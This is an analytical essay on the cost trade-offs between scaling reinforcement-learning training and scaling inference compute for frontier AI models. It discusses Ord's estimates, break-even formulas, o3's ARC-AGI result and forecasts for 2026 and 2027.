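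Better chips and serving software make inference cheaper, and there is some evidence of how much. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much work. In Roodman's comparison with older technologies, the price of compute historically fell about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying 1.8 by 1.5 gives 2.7, and dividing 13 by 2.7 leaves a factor of nearly 5 for better models and lower profit margins. This split is only approximate, because the figures cover different periods and the data on compute prices end in 2001. At the two-to-one ratio of slopes, supplying that factor of 5 through RL alone would require RL compute to grow about 25-fold each year.

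Faster chips and better software reduce the price of RL as well as serving, because RL consists largely of generating text. If they cut $R$ and $c$ by the same factor, the break-even number of queries doesn't change, so cheaper serving doesn't necessarily make inference a better purchase than RL. Only savings specific to answering, such as moving users to a smaller model after RL, lower $c$ relative to $R$ and so raise the number of queries at which the next tenfold increase in RL pays for itself.

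## Allowing for gains that need both RL and longer reasoning

The break-even formulas treat RL and longer reasoning as separate ways to raise the score by the same amount. But much of the gain from RL appears only when the model also reasons for longer. RL may improve a model's answers with the same amount of reasoning, and it may let the model make good use of far longer chains of thought. It can also raise the score at which extra reasoning stops helping. Only the improvement with the same amount of reasoning comes without higher inference costs.

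### Ord's split of the gain in Claude Sonnet 3.7

Measuring how much each source contributes requires comparing a reasoning model with the model its developer started from. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and assumed that Anthropic had built it on the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, which users call Sonnet 3.6. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier compared the same two models, running 3.7 with and without its thinking mode, and suggested that RL and longer reasoning each supplied about half of the gain. But even with thinking turned off, 3.7 wrote about twice as much as 3.6, so some of the half they credited to RL came from extra tokens.

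Ord corrected for this by plotting scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic axis. The results for Sonnet 3.7 lay close to a straight line, which he used to estimate what the model would score if it used as few tokens as 3.6. The difference between this estimate and 3.6's actual score is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the rise, up to 3.7's best score, comes from longer reasoning.

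| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the chains of thought were up to 30 times as long, so the 28 points amount to about 19 per tenfold increase in inference. On GPQA Diamond, they were more than ten times as long. The AIME split is the least certain, because 3.6 scored so close to zero that a straight line fits the curve poorly there. Ord says that with any S-curve, the gain at equal length is still by far the smaller part.

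If Sonnet 3.7 started from something better than 3.6, part of the gain at equal length came from that better starting point, and RL contributed even less. Anthropic's loss figures, published a year later, fit Ord's assumption because both models have the same pretraining loss, but 3.7 could still have had other improvements made after pretraining. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, from the first generation of reasoning models. Ord wanted to know what ten times more RL would do to the line for an existing reasoning model, and whether it would allow still longer chains. Outsiders can't easily find out, because each new public model also includes improvements unrelated to RL.

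The percentages depend on the order in which Ord adds the two ingredients, which is RL first and length second. If Sonnet 3.6 had first been given thirty times as many tokens and gained nothing from them on MATH, RL would have brought all 34 points. Both orders are legitimate, and they give different percentages because 28 of the points would need RL and length together. If 3.6 could have gained 10 points from the extra tokens, say by taking the most common of 30 answers, then RL would be worth 6 points at the short length and 24 at the long one. Ord's chart shows 3.6 at only one length, so it can't show how much length alone would have added. His 82% is therefore a good guide to how much of the gain carries a recurring cost, but not to how much would have been possible without RL.

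### Charging the joint cost to the joint gain

Suppose a model scores 40% on some benchmark and will cost $100 million to run over its lifetime. A $10 million RL run would raise its score to 45% at the current answer length. Using ten times as many tokens per answer would raise the score to only 42% without the RL run, but to 65% with it. The longer answers would raise the lifetime inference cost to $1 billion.

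| What changes | Gain | Extra cost | Points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, with answers at the present length | 5 points | $10 million | 0.5 |
| RL, with answers already ten times as long | 23 points | $10 million | 2.3 |
| RL and longer answers together | 25 points | $910 million | 0.027 |

A developer can use the figure of 0.5 to judge whether the RL is worthwhile for users who will keep to short answers. If users will pay for long answers anyway, the right figure is 2.3, because the $1 billion bill is then the same with or without RL. A developer deciding whether to replace the present product with one that reasons for ten times as long needs the figure of 0.027.

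Dividing the whole 25-point gain by the $10 million spent on RL gives 2.5 points per $1 million, about 91 times the true rate for RL and longer reasoning together. Readers can easily make this mistake when an announcement compares a new reasoning model's best score with its predecessor's and mentions only the cost of training.

Buying RL and longer answers together is much better value if the model is used less. If its lifetime inference bill were $1 million instead of $100 million, the two would cost $19 million and bring 1.3 points per $1 million. The developer could also lengthen only some answers. If one query in five gets the longer reasoning, and those queries are typical of the rest, the average gain is 9 points for $190 million, or 0.047 points per $1 million. This is better value than lengthening every answer because RL alone cheaply adds 5 points across all queries, and the developer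 pays for the more expensive 20 points on only a fifth of them.

The break-even point for a tenfold RL increase needs a similar correction. The working slope of 15 points comes from the o1 curve, and OpenAI hasn't said how much longer the model's answers became as training went on. Suppose the RL step also makes the average answer $L$ times as long. It then costs $9R$ for training plus $(L-1)I$ for inference, compared with $2.16\,I$ for getting 15 points from longer reasoning alone. RL is cheaper when

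$$R < \frac{3.16-L}{9}\,I.$$

If answers stay the same length, the threshold is still 24% of lifetime inference spending. If they double in length, the threshold falls to 13%, and at the inference slope of 30 the extra length accounts for 9 of the 15 points. If they become 3.16 times as long, length accounts for the whole gain and RL is never the cheaper option. This assumes that the existing model could have used the extra length without more RL. If it couldn't, there is no cheaper alternative to RL.

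### Tasks that more inference can't reach

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ord's later essay on how well RL scales argued, as the main objection to his exchange rate, that Ord had looked only at the part of the curve where extra inference still helps. Every model's curve flattens eventually, and training raises the level at which it flattens. GPT-5 with an enormous inference budget is much better than GPT-4 with the same budget, so no amount of extra reasoning would bring GPT-4 level, and there is no exchange rate between RL and inference for tasks in that gap.

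The commenter also proposed a test of Ord's rule. If Grok 4 had 10,000 times as much RL as an earlier version, the rule implies that the earlier version could match it by using 100 times as much inference. The commenter clearly doubted that it could.

Ord didn't address the Grok example, but he agreed that RL makes more inference useful and said that most of its benefit comes this way. But a developer must still pay for the longer reasoning, so in his view RL doesn't prevent a future in which each use costs 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much. In the preprint version of the essay, Ord concludes that most future gains from RL will require the number of reasoning tokens to grow by further orders of magnitude.

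The commenter replied that this was a much milder claim than the essay's statement that RL was "nearing its effective limit". The commenter added that the next thousandfold increase in RL might well help as much as the last one, by making even longer reasoning useful. Ord conceded that the sentence was stronger than he had intended. They ended up agreeing on how RL and inference work together but disagreeing about whether customers would pay for the result.

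Several measurements support the commenter's claim that training raises the ceiling. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models with token budgets far above the usual ones. Most of the team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They ran each model several times on every task and counted a task as within reach if the model solved it at least twice. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this part of the study, but they needed significantly fewer tokens for those tasks on only four.

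FrontierMath showed the clearest difference between generations. The two oldest models tested on it, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of their successors. Raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on average, on a sample of only 12 problems. Ruiloba Portilla found that extra tokens stopped helping past some point in every release period, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. Neither study isolates RL, because new generations also differ in pretraining.

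Whether a task is out of reach depends partly on whether anything can check the answers. *Metrics of model ability* (2026), a survey of ways to score AI agents from the evaluation group METR, quotes figures for AlphaCode, an early programming system. It solved almost nothing on its first try, over 15% of problems with 1,000 retries, and over 30% with a million. More inference does help in such a case, but the exchange rate is poor, at roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase, and it requires tests that can pick out one good program among thousands of bad ones. RL helped the larger chess models little when one success in 16 attempts was enough, which suggests that some of what RL provides is reliability, and that retries can replace it when answers are easy to check. The commenter's objection is strongest for long tasks whose answers are hard to check, because a model that nearly always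 fails has no way to separate its rare successes from its failures.

### Spending more because the task is larger

Inference spending can also rise because people are giving models larger tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, proposes dividing the cost of the AI's work by what a person would charge for the same task, and reserves the term "inference scaling" for cases in which that ratio rises.

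For example, suppose a one-hour task costs $100 when a person does it and $2 when a model does. If the next model can do a ten-hour task for $20, the cost per task has risen tenfold, but the model still costs 2% as much as the person, and developers could repeat this kind of progress many times. If the next model instead does the one-hour task better but costs $20, it costs 20% as much as the person, and another fivefold increase would make it as expensive as the person.

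Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, expects a model's cost to grow in proportion to task length up to some point, beyond which longer tasks take disproportionately more compute. Better models reach that point at longer task lengths. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably came from spending much more relative to human cost. His charts use invented data to explain the idea, so they aren't evidence for it.

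Ord replied the same day. In METR's data on how long a task each model can complete at a given cost, he found that the early part of the curve was even better than proportional, with task length growing as roughly the fifth power of compute for some models. That strengthens Greenblatt's case for treating the early part separately. But the curves of OpenAI's models, apart from o1-preview, crossed one another. Ord had expected a model with more RL, such as o3, to be cheaper than o1 at every task length, but it was cheaper at some lengths and more expensive at others. He had also noticed that the most economical operating point could become more expensive from one model to the next, even per hour of human work. He agreed with Greenblatt that some growth in inference is harmless and some is a problem, but wasn't sure Greenblatt had drawn the line between them in the right place.

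Greenblatt answered that METR's curves don't show the best a model can do at each cost, because they come from cutting an agent off partway through a run it had planned for a larger budget. An agent that finishes its work only near the end looks useless at low cost, as GPT-5 did. Ord accepted this point, which weakens his evidence about crossing curves and for the fifth power.

Later data partly support Greenblatt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compares human working time with the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed, for 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The number of tokens grows with human time to the power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If the price per token stays the same, the cost relative to human work falls at the low end of that range and stays constant at the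 high end.

But AISI also gives round numbers that are hard to reconcile with this: thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. By those numbers, a 40-hour week of work would take about 1,000 times as many tokens as an hour, for 40 times as much work. If those numbers are closer to the truth for very long tasks, agents do become more expensive relative to people as tasks get longer.

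AISI's tests of a single model at different budgets fit the less favorable picture. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the cybersecurity tasks they could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. The limit rose 20-fold and task length sevenfold, so the limit per hour of human work nearly tripled. Actual spending can be lower than the limit, since many runs finish early. Still, the same increase in budget seems to lead to both larger tasks and more spending per hour of human work, so the same spending will often fall into both of Greenblatt's categories.

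### Reasoning for longer than in training

Whether longer reasoning helps without more RL depends on how far a model can go beyond the lengths it practiced in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, Forethought, November 2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at roughly the largest amount of compute per task used in training from models that keep improving past it, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation. If RL used chains of up to 100,000 tokens, a model without this ability gains nothing from reasoning for a million. Tillman thinks that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 lacked it, and that AI companies began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

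One unusually long training task shouldn't change the classification, so Tillman sets the boundary, $N$, at the point where 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than $N$ each. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope, $p$, compares the gain beyond $N$ with what the earlier curve would have predicted:

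$$\text{score} = f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)],$$

where $C$ is the compute used on the task and $f$ is the curve fitted below $N$. If that curve predicts 30 more points from a tenfold increase and $p$ is 0.5, the model gains 15.

In the break-even rule, this slope multiplies $b$. When $p$ is 0.5, the break-even RL budget rises from half of lifetime inference spending to all of it. Below that budget, the next dollar does more in RL. When $p$ is zero, longer reasoning brings no gain until the developer trains on longer attempts.

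If generating attempts accounts for most of the cost of RL, training with attempts ten times as long makes the run nearly ten times as expensive. In the earlier example, the $10 million RL run would cost about $100 million. The joint cost of RL and longer answers would rise only from $910 million to $1 billion for the model with a $100 million inference bill, but from $19 million to $109 million for the model with a $1 million bill. Extrapolation therefore saves the most on rare, very long tasks, such as research problems, where the cost of training would be hard to justify.

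How well it works is still uncertain. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields where a model can recognize small steps forward, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. He expects better management of long contexts and teams of agents to raise those ceilings further. In an undated forum comment, Ord guesses that the curves become slightly less steep once the reasoning outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once (a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol). Once the window is full, the model has to replace its earlier work with a summary, which loses detail.

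McFadyen and colleagues used such summaries in their experiments whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, all six stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. These results fit Tillman's view that the field matters, but they don't show how far the models can reason beyond the lengths used in training, because the companies don't publish those lengths. The token totals also include text that the models reread at each step.

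### Choosing the comparison

Each decision calls for holding something different constant.

| Decision | Hold constant | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| Whether RL improves answers without making them longer | Reasoning length | Points per dollar of RL |
| Whether RL or longer reasoning is the cheaper way to a target | Score | Full cost of each route, including longer answers caused by RL |
| How to divide a budget between RL and inference | Total cost | Best score each plan can reach |
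| Whether AI is becoming more expensive relative to people | Task | AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost |

In every row, the models should face the same set of tasks. Otherwise, a new model that attempts week-long projects can look less efficient than an old one that only answered questions.

Comparing the cost of reaching a given score works only when both routes can reach it. As METR's survey points out, the spending needed to reach a score is finite only for a model that can reach it. In the example with the $10 million RL run, if the old model can use at most ten times the tokens, longer reasoning alone can't get it to 60% at any price. Comparing scores at the same total cost still works. For about $910 million extra, the developer can get 65% from RL and longer answers together or 42% from longer answers alone. When the gain depends on both RL and length, the developer should compare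 whole plans at the same total cost, including training and lifetime inference.

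## Checking published conclusions for a confusion of the two measures

Few of the best-known conclusions about RL and inference compare whole plans at the same total cost. Most rest on the gain per tenfold increase, the size of the training bill or the gain between one release and the next, and readers mistake them for claims about value for money. Ord supplied many of the figures but rarely made that mistake. He writes in his paper that RL training has "so far been a good deal" only because it started from such a small base.

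### Equal multiples read as equal amounts

One reader's notes on Ord's series, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe him as working out how much RL and inference each bring "for a given amount of compute". But the result they report, that ten times more RL is worth about three times more inference, compares multiples. The gain from a given amount of compute also depends on the two starting budgets. With the working slopes of 15 points per tenfold increase for RL and 30 for inference, 100 extra units of compute could produce a larger gain in either one, depending on those budgets.

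| Present budgets | 100 more units on RL | 100 more units on inference |
|---|---|---|
| RL 10, inference 1,000 | 15.6 points | 1.2 points |
| RL 500, inference 1,000 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| RL 1,000, inference 10 | 0.6 points | 31.2 points |

The exchange rate is the same in all three rows. The notes evidently take the base into account, since another passage explains that developers turned to RL despite its worse scaling because each improvement was cheap after so much spending on pretraining. But a reader who remembered only the phrase about a given amount of compute would choose inference in the first row and get about a thirteenth of the available gain.

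The word "efficient" can mislead in the same way. In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI wrote that for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, it often seems more efficient to scale inference than RL. This is true per tenfold increase in compute. Per dollar, it holds for small increases only if the RL budget is above about half of lifetime inference spending, and the reply gives neither budget. A footnote adds that the returns to inference may be better than Ord's estimate, because he mostly left out methods such as taking the best of many answers. Higher returns would lower the threshold, but the per-dollar claim still couldn't be checked without the two budgets.

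Ord himself follows the phrase "breathtakingly inefficient" almost immediately with the remark that RL had been a good deal. His exchange rate still holds for multiples of compute, subject to all the doubts about the o1 chart. For the researcher with a thousand questions, inference is also more efficient in dollars.

### Ord's "end of the line for cheap RL-scaling"

Ord has raised his estimate of how much further RL can be scaled. In the October 2025 version, he allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL. In the November paper, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more. By February 2026, in the discussion thread by Tremlett and Ord, he thought that roughly one tenfold increase remained before RL matched pretraining. He expected that companies could afford another tenfold increase after that, since GPT-4.5 had already used ten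 times more pretraining compute.

In each version, Ord judges the cost of RL by comparing it with pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, which is a good reason to stop calling RL cheap. But showing that longer reasoning is cheaper would also require a figure for lifetime inference spending. Ord counted inference spending when he called early RL a great deal, but left it out when he discussed RL after parity with pretraining.

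In the earlier example, a developer at parity spends 100 units each on pretraining and RL and 1,000 on lifetime inference. The next tenfold increase in RL costs 900 units, and the matching increase in inference costs 2,162. RL would still be cheaper if the extra training doubled the length of the average answer, adding 1,000 units to the inference bill. But the following tenfold increase in RL would cost 9,000 units, while inference could match it for the same 2,162.

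A developer in this position would do better to raise both budgets. The next table gives the cheapest combination for each gain, using the working slopes and holding pretraining compute fixed.

| Gain from the present level | RL budget | Inference budget | RL and inference together, compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 15 points | 630 | 1,260 | 1.7 times |
| 30 points | 1,360 | 2,710 | 3.7 times |
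| 45 points | 2,920 | 5,850 | 8 times |

By contrast, raising RL from 1 unit to 100 would have brought 30 points while increasing the combined bill by only 10%, because RL was a tiny part of a large budget. Once RL has its proper share, each further 15 points requires multiplying total spending by about 2.15, so how fast scores rise depends on how fast the developer can increase that total. If spending triples in a year, as OpenAI's compute spending has, the formula gives a gain of about 21 points. The gain is 27 points if spending quadruples, as at Anthropic, and 14 if it only doubles.

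A commenter on the forum copy of Ord's essay put the limit in the same place. The commenter said that the cost of training had been rising about sixfold every two years and that the industry could finance perhaps two or three more years at that pace, with the slowdown probably starting earlier. Even a flat budget would buy more each year. In his essay for Forethought, Ord used estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of three a year and that cheaper chips cut the price of compute by a further factor of 1.4. If those rates apply to both RL and inference, together they have the same effect as increasing spending about fourfold each year.

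Ord's arithmetic about the next millionfold increase in RL is also right, but it describes a GPT-sized jump made through RL alone, which is the most expensive way to get one. By his own estimates, the jump takes two orders of magnitude of pretraining, three of inference or six of RL. One order of magnitude of each therefore supplies a half, a third and a sixth of the jump, so a tenfold increase in all three would be enough if the gains simply add and there is enough text for the pretraining. Ord doubts that there is enough text. If pretraining stays fixed, a developer that started from the best division of compute between RL and inference would need 100 times more of each. That would still cost an enormous amount, but it is a much smaller obstacle than a millionfold increase in RL.

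### Information per token and the slope of the curve

Ord's explanation for RL's shallow slope began with an argument about information, which Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) sets out in full. In pretraining, picking the next token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. But a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of the run. In RL with a simple pass or fail, the model learns at most one bit per attempt. If an attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 1/30,000 of the pretraining estimate. For agents working on tasks that take a million tokens, it is about 1/3,000,000.

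Ord cautions that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, which it may not reach. He also notes that a developer can supply more than one bit by giving partial credit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a message board rarely is.

Even if the ratio is correct, it doesn't explain a shallow slope, because a constant ratio shifts the line without changing its slope. Jacob Hilton almost certainly wrote the comment that made this objection. Ord's reply thanks "Jacob", and Hilton had posted a paper on the same forum in 2023 about how the length of a task affects scaling laws. To explain the slope, Ord needed the change in information per token over a run.

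Hilton suggested three ways the handicap could grow. First, a model that succeeds almost every time learns little from another success, although this may be no worse in RL than in pretraining, and a developer can counter it with harder problems. Second, attempts get longer. Third, the model may overfit to its training problems, so less of what it learns helps on the benchmark. Hilton expected the third effect to shrink because companies would spend more on data once compute became the larger expense.

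Ord conceded that his explanation didn't "seem to be quite the right shape", and replied with the calculation in which the slope halves because attempts lengthen steadily. Hilton agreed and gave the general result that if the length of an attempt grows as the $k$th power of the number of training steps, the slope against compute is smaller by a factor of $k+1$.

The DeepSeek-R1 run used as the example falls a little short of halving the slope, because its responses already averaged 500 tokens at the start. If length rose in a straight line to 9,000 tokens at step 8,000, the compute used by step 8,000 was about 51 times the compute used by step 800, and the slope between those steps was 58% of what it would have been at constant length. Between steps 80 and 800 it was 81%. The effect therefore grows during the run and reaches a full halving only when responses are many times longer than at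 the start. OpenAI hasn't published response lengths for o1, so growth in length remains a possible explanation of the two-to-one ratio.

Ord's November paper still says that the poor scaling "fits with" RL's information inefficiency. The information argument doesn't directly affect the price comparison either, because the gain from the next dollar depends only on the slope and the present budget. The score the model has reached already reflects any constant handicap.

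Ord's suspicion that learning so few bits makes RL narrow holds up better than the rest of his argument. He thinks RL can take a model past human level on the tasks it practices but improves other tasks less than pretraining did. In February 2026 he added that companies apply RL mainly where they can verify the answers and care about the results, so benchmark gains have become less representative of gains on other tasks. If so, a gain per dollar measured on mathematics overstates what buyers will get for other kinds of work.

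### Projecting the cheap years forward

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its researcher Noam Brown noted that o1 had come out only three months earlier. "We have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI's o3 suggests AI models are scaling in new ways*. He was measuring gain per month and made no claim about cost, but anyone who projects that pace forward by repeating the same step needs to know how much the step cost and how much the next ones will cost.

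By Ord's illustrative ratios, o3's total training compute was 1.1 times its pretraining compute. Increasing RL compute tenfold every three months would raise the total to 2, 11, 101 and, after a year, 1,001 times pretraining compute, or about 900 times o3's total. The first increase would add less compute than a second pretraining run. Brown's forecast could come true only if OpenAI found other sources of progress. Companies did find some, including better RL methods, new kinds of tasks and, later, a return to pretraining.

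The same article quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicting faster progress in 2025 than in 2024. This more modest forecast did well. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) judges that reasoning models and RL probably pushed progress in 2025 somewhat above its earlier trend. At the start of that year, the essay's author had given some weight to RL causing faster progress than the trend, but later concluded that even this had been too optimistic.

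The essay mainly responds to people who expected another jump once companies obtained good training environments. Its author thinks better environments had already driven much of the progress of 2024 and 2025, so companies would need more such improvements just to stay on that trend.

Redwood Research also estimates the cost of building training environments, which a count of RL operations leaves out. Training on one hard software task might take 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 of compute. The essay suggests that spending a similar order of magnitude on the environment could be reasonable. If a larger run needs new environments throughout, that could roughly double the price of the step. In the example with pretraining and RL at 100 units each, the tenfold increase would cost about 1,800 units instead of 900 and keep only a narrow advantage over longer reasoning.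 The early steps were cheap partly because companies could use existing mathematics problems and coding tests.

### o3's first ARC-AGI score

o3's most striking result was on the ARC-AGI puzzles. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, announced that o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times more compute. He called this a "step-function increase" and contrasted it with GPT-4o's 5% (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). Many people took the result to mean that AI had closed most of the gap to human performance in the three months since o1.

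In January 2025 Ord objected that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost. Even o3's low setting used more than ten times the compute of o1's, and the gap at the high setting was the thousandfold one already described. Ord didn't name the people who had overlooked this, and the public statements were more careful than the impression they left. Chollet gave the factor of 172 next to the score. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 oh my*, Brown himself thought people were reading too much into the ARC-AGI result. Clark wrote that everyone who had said scaling was hitting a wall was wrong, but The Decoder, reporting on his newsletter, also noted that this kind of scaling makes running costs harder to predict.

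If o3's high setting cost about $3,000 a puzzle, its low setting cost about $17, or $23 for each puzzle solved. The high setting solved 11.8 more puzzles in every hundred, and each additional solved puzzle cost about $25,000. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the score by 5 points, far below the usual 30, because o3 was already near the top of the curve.

Some of the gap between the models came from inference too. At the usual 30 points per tenfold increase, ten times more inference would have raised o1's low-setting score from 25% to about 55%. That leaves roughly 20 points of o3's lower score for better training, and some of those came from training on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following spring scored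 41% at low compute and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder. That was about 20 points better than o1 but well below the preview.

Chollet's claim still holds as a statement about what had become possible at some price. If o1 would have leveled off well below 88% with any amount of inference compute, then o3 raised the highest achievable score, which Ord counts as real progress. But it doesn't follow that this performance had become available to ordinary users in three months.

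Ord's estimate of the delay now looks too long. He assumed that costs would fall about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold fall would take five years. The same fall would take between three and a little over four years at Epoch AI's February 2026 estimate of five- to tenfold a year, and 2.7 years at the 13-fold rate that Roodman found later. These rates cover several benchmarks, so none of them gives a date for ARC-AGI.

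ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, changed its reporting to require a cost figure, and the page now labeled ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Entrants in its Kaggle contest get $50 of compute for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle. Even reported dollar costs need some care. ARC Prize later recalculated o3's costs using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, so the dollar figures changed although the compute did not.

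### Ord's forecast for 2026 and 2027

In the February 2026 thread, the forum member Ben West asked Ord whether progress continuing in a straight line through the end of the year would be evidence of a new source of growth. Ord answered that he expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and appreciable slowing from 2027. He expected RL to scale up by another tenfold or more and new compute to arrive, and he saw room for better research and engineering. Earlier in the thread, he had guessed that scaling would become about half as important to progress as it had been since 2020.

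The formula gives a similar answer. While RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, as Epoch AI estimated, the working slope implies gains of 36 to 60 points a year from RL alone, with little added to the total budget. Once RL has caught up and both budgets grow three- or fourfold a year, RL and inference together add 21 to 27 points a year. The contribution from compute therefore falls by at least a quarter and possibly by well over half. These figures are useful only for comparing the two periods, because several years of such gains would exceed the range of any single benchmark.

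Even the slight slowing had not appeared by December 2026. Models kept improving quickly throughout the year, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster. Ord's main prediction was for 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong.

Ord also warned that some benchmarks might not show a falling gain per dollar because they ignore cost. Scores can keep rising if developers keep spending more on each task. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, a larger token limit increased the length of the longest task completed sevenfold with no change in the model. Prices suggest the opposite trend, though, because the cost of reaching a fixed score fell faster than Ord had assumed.

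The forecast is harder to test because Ord derived it from the returns to particular ways of using compute, and companies changed those methods during the year and went back to pretraining. Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. This fits Ord's view that compute would matter less, but not his expectation that progress would therefore slow. By the second half of 2026, Ord was writing about large swarms of agents, including an OpenAI swarm of 1,200. In a forum comment, he suggested that adding agents might become competitive with longer reasoning once a chain of thought outgrows the context window.

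If RL on the old methods did flatten, these changes could have hidden it. But a forecaster could say the same about any year of fast progress, and a forecast that can always be defended this way is little help in predicting when a slowdown will come. Redwood Research argues that steady progress has always depended on new methods replacing exhausted ones, so the exhaustion of one method is weak evidence that overall progress will slow. Ord accepts that new methods may keep arriving and argues only that nobody can count on them.

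A direct test would run last year's training method with ten times more RL and measure the gain at a fixed cost per answer. Only the companies can do this. Outsiders can at best compare successive models at the same cost per task, which would still mix the effect of RL with that of every other improvement.

### A checklist for new claims

1. Identify what the gain is divided by. It may be a tenfold increase, an extra dollar, a month or a model release, and none of these converts into another without more information.
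2. Put a low and a high value on the RL budget and on lifetime inference spending. If the same option wins throughout the range, the exact figures don't matter. If the answer flips, the claim is unsupported until someone publishes them.
3. Work out who pays. A developer with billions of queries and a customer with a thousand can correctly reach opposite conclusions from the same curves.
4. See whether the better-trained model also writes longer answers or practiced on the benchmark, and take those effects out of the gain credited to RL.
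5. Compare the options at the same score or the same total cost, and check that neither curve has flattened there.
6. For a forecast, calculate how much the whole budget must grow for the trend to continue. Then ask what result would count against the forecast if the methods change in the meantime.
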